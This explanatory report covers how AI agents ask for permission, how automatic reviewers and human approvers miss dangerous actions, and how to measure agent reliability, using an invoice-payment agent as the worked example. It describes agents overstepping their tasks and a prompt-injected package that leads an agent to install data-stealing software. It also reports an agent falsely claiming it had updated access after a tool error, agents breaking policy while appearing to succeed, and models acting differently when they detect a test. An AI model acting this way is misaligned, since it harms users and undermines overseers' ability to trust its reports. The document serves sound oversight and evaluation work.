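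In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents. The proposals had three aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software instead of another AI model. None fully achieved all three. The commercial agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could hardly inspect or control.

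### How an automatic reviewer works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a reviewer. Fixed rules allow harmless actions, such as reading a file, and a model judges the rest. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of the tool calls, which could include instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

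The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about the calls it has flagged. On 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of real dangers missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 recorded cases of overreach. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

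When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system brings in a person. OpenAI's agent Codex has a similar reviewer. OpenAI reports that this reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it checks, and that sessions stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than under manual approval. People who use these systems therefore make very few decisions themselves. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November, automatic review was the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan.

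### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic justified that change with an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

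Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Readers can also work out from the published counts how these decisions overlapped.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Of the 116 commands that got past the reviewer, the testers refused six. Using both checks would therefore have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who has to approve everything adds almost nothing to a reviewer of this quality. A person who decided only a few doubtful cases might add more, but the experiment did not test that.

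Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. Its article reports no rate of false blocks for these sessions, although a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier figure of 0.4% suggests that excessive blocking does not explain the result, but that figure comes from different data. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the remaining 11% and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison worries most about instructions that attackers hide in material the agent reads. In one example, instructions in a software package direct the agent to install a second package that secretly steals data. The installation command looks ordinary, so it is unclear how any reviewer could recognise it as an attack.

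Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode, so people with riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

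### Seven oversteps in eighteen actions

In August 2026, Yan ran an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve every action. A second group answered only the questions that an automatic reviewer forwarded to them. A third group first set a standing rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

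| | Each action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automatic review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups let most of the necessary actions through and reported a strong sense of control.

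The rules had so little effect because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why this group approved so much. People who had chosen "never" saw fewer prompts, so the answers came disproportionately from more permissive participants. That can't be the whole explanation. Even if every automatic block counts as a refusal, 60% of all overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% under action-by-action approval. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt protected by them, but Yan did not ask for their reasons. Yan recruited some members of this group later, without random assignment. Among the participants recruited earlier, the gap was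 slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had set rules.

The automatic review group provides little evidence on whether a model decides better than a person, because Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the participant. It referred all seven oversteps, and participants approved them 46% of the time. If the reviewer had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

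Some of these approvals were not clearly mistakes either. Yan counted any action outside the assigned tasks as overreach, including a phone call to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. In the action-by-action group, 88% approved the call, while only 21% approved a public post about the trip. Excluding the phone call, this group refused 68% of the overreach instead of 60%.

### Why the refusal rates differ so much

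People refused about 60% of the bad actions in Yan's action-by-action group and 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Several conditions differed at once.

| | Anthropic | Yan, action by action |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | One per session, sometimes after more than 50 prompts | 7 of 18 |
| What the prompt contained | A technical command | A plain sentence, such as "Read your private messages" |
| Participants | Paid testers in a coding study | People outside the software industry |
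| Their main job | Coding | Supervising the assistant |

Fatigue explains only a small part of the gap between Anthropic's testers and Yan's participants. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so even early on they did far worse than Yan's participants.

The frequency of bad actions probably matters more. A tester who sees forty harmless commands in a row learns that reading them is a waste of time, while someone who sees a questionable request at every third prompt has a reason to keep reading. But frequency can't be the only factor, because seven in ten prompts in Yan's automatic review group were overreach, and people in that group refused slightly less of it than those who saw all 18 actions.

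Another likely cause is that some problems are easier to see than others. Anyone can see what is wrong with a request to read private messages, but a destructive command may differ from a harmless one by a few characters. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions, while for Anthropic's testers each prompt interrupted other work. Neither group had anything of its own at stake, and people might be more careful with their own money or files. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

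An accounts department can describe a payment as plainly as Yan's prompts did. But forged invoices are rare and the clerk has other work to do, so the clerk's situation is closer to Anthropic's set-up. The department should plan for the lower refusal rate until its own tests give a better one.

### A reviewer that doesn't know the rules

Anthropic's 89% figure applies to commands that look dangerous in themselves. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested automatic reviewers on ordinary actions aimed at the wrong target. In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't mention that it may delete only the user's own. The agent then tries to delete a colleague's files.

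| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% |

Of these 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The benchmark omits these rules on purpose, so the reviewers could not fairly be expected to catch the violations. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request saying which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. On the same recorded actions, the reviewers now approved 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. Without the added sentence, a more powerful reviewing model did not consistently improve the results.

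The added sentence helped the agents even more than it helped the reviewers. When the agents repeated 384 tasks with it, none proposed an out-of-scope action. These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete, which a department's own rules never are. Still, the result suggests that writing down the limits helps more than adding another check.

Most invoice errors resemble these cases. Paying suppliers is routine for the agent, and only the department's rules and records show whether a particular supplier should get a particular amount. An automatic reviewer at the payment gate therefore needs access to the workflow contract.

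A reviewer also needs the facts of the case. When a command named a job only by its number, reviewers that knew the rules but could not read earlier tool results approved 60% of the wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when they could read those results. A reviewer asked to approve "release payment 48213" would have the same difficulty. Giving the reviewer everything the agent has read would expose it to planted instructions, but the harness could look up the payee, amount and account itself and pass on only those fields.

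Explicit rules did not remove every error. Codex's reviewer rated some actions as poorly authorised and approved them anyway, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A fixed program should therefore enforce any absolute limit.

### Human attention as a limited resource

The obvious response to missed dangers is to send more actions to people. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that this can make a system less safe, because each harmless request uses up attention that a dangerous one will need. The argument rests on a simple model of a tiring reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at the ℓ-th request is

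r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. When C is 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous requests up to the 25th, half at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

Suppose one clerk with this capacity reviews all 200 of a day's payments, and bad payments can be anywhere in the queue. The clerk catches 38% of the bad payments on average. Now suppose a script releases the clean matches and sends the clerk only 30 doubtful payments, which include 90% of the bad ones. The clerk catches 99% of the bad payments in that group, or 89% of all bad payments. The script improves on full review as long as it sends the clerk more than about 38% of the bad payments.

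Turan simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents. A language model scored the risk of most of them, and the system escalated every action above a chosen score.

| Capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | If the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In the simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let a malicious one through 40% of the time if 50 harmless actions came before it, while a system that escalated 26% let none through at that volume. A fraudster could similarly send an accounts department dozens of trivial invoices before a forged one.

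Turan says that this result comes from a model. The model assumes that reviewers tire, which nobody measured, and the benefit of escalating less follows from that assumption. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, far more than in normal work. Anthropic's figures support the assumed decline, but they contradict the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. In Yan's study, the groups with fewer prompts did not refuse more, perhaps because 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. The capacity argument is a good reason not to escalate everything, but a department can't use its percentages to decide how much to escalate.

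Salerno and colleagues found similar habits in 18 interviews and a survey in which 107 practitioners answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. These are self-reports from volunteers who may care more than most about permissions, so actual attention is probably lower. People also ration their attention sensibly, since 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

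Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who only approve an agent's work gradually lose the skill they need to judge it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in industrial automation in 1983. A clerk who hasn't matched an invoice by hand for a year may no longer notice a bad match. Mitchell and colleagues reply to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions. Their paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiment. It suggests that reviewers regularly do the work without AI, which would require little of the department.

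### Showing the consequence

People also approve bad actions because the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. Hossain and colleagues tested this with the kind of attack described earlier, in which an agent asks to send an approved auditor a file it built from forbidden invoice rows. The 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests, using one of four kinds of prompt.

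| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt includes the user's restriction verbatim and the exact file and recipient. It also shows, in one place, that the file comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Each statement links to the recorded events behind it. The prompt leaves the reviewer to judge whether the action breaks the restriction.

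Most of the improvement came from simply supplying the information. Arranging it brought a further reduction of 7.9 points after adjustment, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Where the violation depended on several intermediate steps, volunteers wrongly approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and the same number with the consequence prompt. Half of the requests were harmful, which probably kept the volunteers alert. A clerk who sees one forged invoice in a thousand may stop reading even a well-written prompt. The experiment also did not include wrong summaries, which could mislead a reviewer who trusts them.

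### Designing the payment gate

At 33 seconds each, 200 payments a day would take a clerk almost two hours of concentrated reading, while 30 would take about 17 minutes. The department should therefore write standing rules that decide most cases. A script could release payments under $500 if the invoice matches and the supplier's account hasn't changed, and it could refuse any payment to an account outside the register. Only the remaining cases would go to the clerk. A rule to ask before every payment would bring back the 200 daily prompts, even though it sounds more cautious.

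The approval prompt should say what the action will do, in words a clerk would use: "Pay $4,000 to this supplier. The account changed last week. After 9 a.m. on Thursday, only the supplier can return the money." The harness should take these facts from the register and its own log, because the agent's description may repeat a forger's false claims. The approval should cover only that payee, account and amount.

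The last sentence of that prompt tells the clerk how long the payment remains reversible. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing this and giving stronger warnings for actions that nobody can undo. For reversible actions, Yan suggests replacing the prompt with a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Salerno and colleagues also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just one action. After one of their interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. A clerk who suspects fraud therefore needs a button that freezes the whole invoice. The researchers also warn against turning repeated approvals into automatic permission, because users may have approved in haste.

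None of this shows whether the clerk is still reading. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. The department could occasionally insert an invented payment with a changed bank account, which the harness would discard whatever the clerk decided, much as in Anthropic's experiment. A few tests prove little, because a clerk who catches 10 out of 10 could still be missing up to 26% of such cases (at 95% confidence). Catching 30 out of 30 lowers that limit to 10%, but 30 tests take six weeks at one per working day.

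Planted cases also mean that the clerk sees bad payments more often, which gives the clerk a reason to keep looking. The clerk should know that tests occur but not when. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the results to rate employees. If a clerk misses several planted payments, the department should first consider a break, a change of task or a shorter queue.

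## Reliability and how far evaluations can show it

A tired clerk may approve a bad payment, so the department also needs to know how often the agent will propose one. A demonstration in which the agent processes a difficult invoice correctly shows only that it is capable of the task. A reliable agent does the task consistently, even when the invoice has a new layout or the bank responds slowly, and its failures do limited harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work someone checks, but not for a system that acts on its own.

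### Succeeding every time

The simplest measure of reliability is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass^k = p^k and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt at a task will succeed in all of five attempts 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and in at least one of them 99.999% of the time. The same agent can therefore look mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on which measure a vendor quotes.

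The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k, because it matters how the failures are spread over the tasks.

| Success rate per attempt | Average | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 59% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 66% |
| 100% on nine tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the last row is the easiest to work with, as long as the department can recognise the tasks it always fails and give them to a clerk. Testers have to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results, because raising the overall average to the fifth power would give 59% in all three rows.

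In practice nobody knows p, so testers estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no failure:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, this gives 126/252, or 50%. The simple formula would give 0.9^5, or 59%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the simple formula overestimates reliability on average. They also warn that a perfect record doesn't prove the agent will always succeed.

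Many suppliers send an accounts department nearly the same invoice every month. If the agent handles each one correctly 99% of the time, about 11% of these suppliers will have at least one error in a year (1 − 0.99¹²).

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, and from that derived four dimensions and twelve metrics for AI agents.

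| Dimension | What the metrics cover | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost across repeated runs | The agent accepts an invoice on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions | The agent misreads the due date after a software update changes the date format |
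| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results (three metrics) | The agent is 95% confident in a wrong match |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | The agent pays the wrong amount |

The metrics are meant to be separate from accuracy. Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. With five runs per task, a task scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. It scores 1 if the agent succeeds in all five or in none, so an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score.

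Two of the predictability metrics, calibration and discrimination, are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence in the runs that succeed than in those that fail. An agent that reports 80% every time and succeeds in 80% of cases is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which results are wrong. The third metric, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination.

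The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated customers, and the researchers used 26 of its airline tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tool calls fail. They asked each agent how confident it was after it had finished, and had another model, GPT-4o, look for rule violations.

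Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rewording instructions as a hurried person might type them, with typos and abbreviations, noticeably lowered the accuracy of several models on GAIA.

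Agents appeared to cope well with failing tools, but this part of the test was mild. The test software made 20% of tool calls fail, then automatically retried each of them up to three times. According to the published pseudocode, only about 2% of calls reached the agent as failures (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). An agent making ten calls would meet no failures in about four runs out of five. The harsher faults in *UndoBench* cut completion rates by more than half.

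Calibration improved in recent models, especially Claude models, but every model was still overconfident on the airline tasks. Picking the runs with the highest confidence gave modestly better results than picking at random for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and no better results for the other models. An accounts department should therefore not use an agent's confidence to decide which invoices skip review unless it has tested this on its own invoices.

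Newer models also broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. The rarity of severe violations also depends on how errors were classified. GPT-4o graded them from 0 to 10, and its instructions described 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the researchers counted scores up to 8 as medium when they calculated the safety metric.

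### Objections to the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used only one harness for each. A different harness might produce a different profile. Their safety results rely on grading by a model. They also switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than the study suggests.

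The overall score is an equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, a weighting the researchers call subjective. They leave safety out so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. A department would do better to look at the separate metrics, since it may care much more about wrong payments than about the order in which the agent opens files. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average for outcome consistency, although its true value is zero.

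Reliability needs to be measured separately because current agents are far from perfect, and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. The researchers accept the more basic objection that a perfect agent would not need this separate measurement, since it would always succeed.

### Newer models and other kinds of work

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and several universities, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model attempted every task 20 times, and an attempt counted as a success only if the final records were exactly right.

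| Model | Average success | Tasks completed all 20 times | Tasks completed sometimes | Tasks never completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 44 | 386 | 77 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 completed nearly twice as many tasks on all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 completed more tasks at least once (462 against 401), so it would score higher if only the best of 20 attempts counted. Opus 5 is the better choice for delegation because more of its failures are on tasks it never completes.

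These results partly disagree with the Princeton study. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, succeeded on every attempt for 9% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so for 46%. Average success rose much less, from 46% to 58%. Some recent models have therefore become far more consistent, at least on this kind of work.

In this comparison, a language model played the customers and sometimes invented facts. An automatic check flagged 24% of the customers' messages as unsupported in conversations with GPT-5.2, and 1.7% in conversations with Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they examined, so the true rates are probably lower. Even so, some of GPT-5.2's inconsistency may have come from the simulated customers.

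The gains also don't carry over to every field. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing work, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 44% of single attempts but had only a 13% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight. The corresponding figures were 69% and 44% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 66% and 31% for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was one of the steadiest models on the business tasks but among the less steady ones here. Consistency seems to depend on the combination of model and task, so a department can't infer it from a benchmark in another field.

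Other kinds of work show similar gaps between succeeding once and succeeding every time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a GPT-5 agent that operated a computer through its screen succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36%. In the programming tests of *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three attempts rather than at least one. The best combination of model and harness in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) did better, scoring 78.8% for three successes out of three, but on only 17 tasks.

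Developers can also train for reliability. Li and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B further, rewarding it for getting the final records right, and its average success rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu analysed the results and found no significant change in the chance of at least one success in five or in 20 attempts. The training seems mostly to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already complete sometimes.

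### Wrong answer keys

These scores are accurate only if the benchmark marks answers correctly. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because a review by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. If all 24 were marked wrongly, a perfect agent would score 52% on all 50.

The Princeton researchers found that accuracy and calibration were both clearly better on the corrected tasks than on the full set. An agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't improve in the same way, which makes sense because an agent that always gives the same answer is marked the same way each time, even if the answer key is wrong.

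A department that tests its agent on past invoices can also use its clerks' decisions as an answer key. But clerks make mistakes, and they may have known things that the file doesn't contain, such as a discount agreed by telephone. Someone should therefore examine every disagreement between the agent and the clerk before counting it as the agent's error. A sample of agreements is also worth examining, since the agent may have repeated a clerk's mistake.

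### Graders that miss failures

Many failed runs look like successes. Li and colleagues examined almost 80,000 failed attempts and asked how many would have passed a simpler check.

| Check | Failed attempts that pass it |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a normal closing message | 85% |
| It also made at least one call that changes records | 81% |
| In addition, the last tool result showed no error | 67% |

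In one of these attempts, an employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access of some kind. The agent then told the employee it had updated the access. A grader that read only the conversation would have passed this run, but comparing the access records revealed the failure. The equivalent check for invoices is to compare the accounting entries and the payment list with what they should contain. This check must also cover unwanted additions and changes, since in 43% of the failed attempts the agent had changed something it should have left alone.

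Testers often use a model to judge questions that can't be settled by comparing records, such as whether an email promises too much. The model's accuracy varies with the question. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 look for rule violations in successful airline runs, then checked by hand all 131 runs it had flagged. GPT-5 was right in 94% to 95% of them. In Li and colleagues' check of simulated customers, people agreed with the graders on only about half of the 60 messages the graders had flagged, but on all 60 they had passed.

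Cao and colleagues' review shows that GPT-5 raised few false alarms, but they did not report a similar review of the runs it passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. A department that uses a model as a grader should have a person read samples of both the runs it flags and the runs it passes.

### Right results by forbidden steps

An agent can reach the right result without following the rules, as in Xiao and colleagues' tests. Cao and colleagues checked runs that τ-bench had scored as successes to see whether the agent had also obeyed the policy, described it correctly, reported data and its own actions truthfully, respected the customer's wishes and answered all questions. Depending on the model and the field, 27% to 78% of these runs failed at least one check.

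| Shop tasks | Success by final record | Success with all conditions met | pass^4 by final record | pass^4 with all conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Mistral's model ranks above Kimi's when only the final record is scored, but below it when the other conditions also count. The stricter score treats all violations alike, so telling a customer something slightly wrong about a fee counts as much as an unauthorised refund. The models are also about a year old. Still, the drop is large enough to matter for invoices. An agent that pays the right amount without looking for a delivery record is right by luck, and the next invoice may be for goods that never arrived.

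### Agents that recognise a test

In experiments, some models have behaved differently when they detected a test. If an agent does this, even a thousand clean runs in tests it detects won't show how it behaves the rest of the time.

The department can make its test harder for the agent to recognise by using real past invoices, the normal instructions and the normal tools. An invented supplier called "Test Company" or a bank account number made of zeros would reveal the test. The department can also use the same checks to compare error rates before and after release. If errors are more common in live work, either the live invoices are harder or the agent behaved better during the test, and the department should reduce the agent's scope until it knows which. Neither measure can rule out that the agent behaves differently when tested, so the limits in the harness and the payment system are still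 necessary after a perfect test.

### How many runs are enough

If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it processes n different invoices without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 invoices is 4.9%. If the agent processes 300 invoices without an error, the department can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For n invoices without an error, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is about 3/n.

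| Failure rate to rule out | Invoices needed with no failure | Invoices needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

In the earlier cost example, letting the agent work without checks was the cheapest option at error rates below 0.97%, so a little over 300 clean invoices would support that choice. If a missed error costs $2,000 instead of $200, the threshold falls to 0.09%, and the department would need about 3,300 clean invoices.

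A strict test also rejects good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of processing 300 invoices without a failure. If the test instead allows one failure in 473 invoices, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 32%. The department has to choose the rule before the test starts. If it adds invoices after each failure until the result looks acceptable, the confidence level no longer holds.

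The calculation requires 300 different invoices. Running 30 invoices ten times each also gives 300 runs, but if the agent's success depends mainly on the invoice, the department has really tested only 30 cases and can rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Milletarì and Kundu express this in a formula for the variance of the average success rate over M tasks with N runs each:

τ²/M + q/(N·M)

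Here τ² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and q measures the random variation between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value.

More runs cannot make up for the wrong mix of test cases. If 1% of invoices come with changed bank details, a random sample of 300 contains about three of them. Even if the agent handles all three correctly, its failure rate on these invoices could be as high as 63%. An average score can hide such a weakness. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, and in one of its task classes, 11 of 13 agents did not solve any task on all three attempts. Important rare cases therefore need their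 own test, with its own number of runs.

### An acceptance test for the invoice agent

A test has to cover the whole deployment. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) includes in the deployment the model and its version, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the environment, because the same product poses a different risk with read-only access than with access to live payments. The paper recommends that the tester set minimum results before the runs start, and that a failed safety minimum block approval however good the average is. It is a working draft, led by the non-profit MLCommons, and reports no trials of the method.

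The department must also define failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts unacceptable steps, such as unauthorised actions, as failures, and counts it as a success when a system stops for a good reason and asks a person. The invoice agent fails if it pays or books something wrongly, makes a promise to a supplier or breaks a rule in its workflow contract, but succeeds if it hands a doubtful case to a clerk. An agent that handed over every invoice would then have a perfect record, so the department also needs a limit on handovers. If the limit were 10% of invoices, one clerk could settle them comfortably.

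With these definitions, the test could look like this.

| Part | Runs | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 300 different past invoices, once each | No failure; at most 10% handed over |
| Repetition | 30 invoices, ten times each, with small changes | All ten runs correct for at least 27 invoices; no wrong payment |
| Rare cases | 60 each of changed bank details, duplicate invoices, partial deliveries and credit notes | No wrong payment in any group |
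| Faults | 60 runs with outages, lost replies and delayed payments | No duplicate payment; every unresolved case reported |
| Trial beside the clerk | One month of live invoices | No wrong payment proposed |

The first four parts add up to 900 runs, which cost about $360 at the earlier price of 40 cents per run. Most of the expense is in preparing the cases and working out the right answers.

The department can vary the layout, date format and spelling of names across the repetitions. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three models searched a shop's database for products from "Vortex Labs". The database had the name without a space, so the search returned nothing and the models reported that the shop didn't carry the products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the empty result as suspicious and searched another way. An invoice agent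 could likewise miss a purchase order because a name is spelled differently.

Sixty clean runs in each group of rare cases rule out a failure rate above 5%. That guarantee is far too weak for forged bank details, so a fixed rule in the payment system has to provide the protection. The department should test this rule with a script that requests forbidden payments directly, since a well-behaved agent may never trigger it. The department should also record each of the agent's blocked attempts to make a forbidden payment. The deployment passes if the rule blocks every forbidden payment, but frequent attempts are a warning about the agent.

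In the fault tests, failures must reach the agent without other software retrying the failed operations first. The department should include a payment that takes effect only after the agent has searched for it, because this case produced many duplicates in Li's experiments.

During the trial beside the clerk, the agent receives the same live invoices, but its payment tool only records what it would have paid. The clerk doesn't see the agent's results, so the two judgements stay independent, and a third person settles any differences. At 4,000 invoices a month, a one-month trial with no errors would rule out an error rate above about 0.075%, which is low enough even if a missed error costs $2,000. A month also includes the rush before the books close and probably a few unforeseen cases. The trial can't show how suppliers respond to the agent's emails or what happens when a real payment goes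 wrong, so the first live payments still need a clerk's approval.

If the agent fails, the department will probably change its instructions and try again. It then needs fresh invoices for the final test. Suppose it tries ten versions, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1% and therefore about a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 40%.

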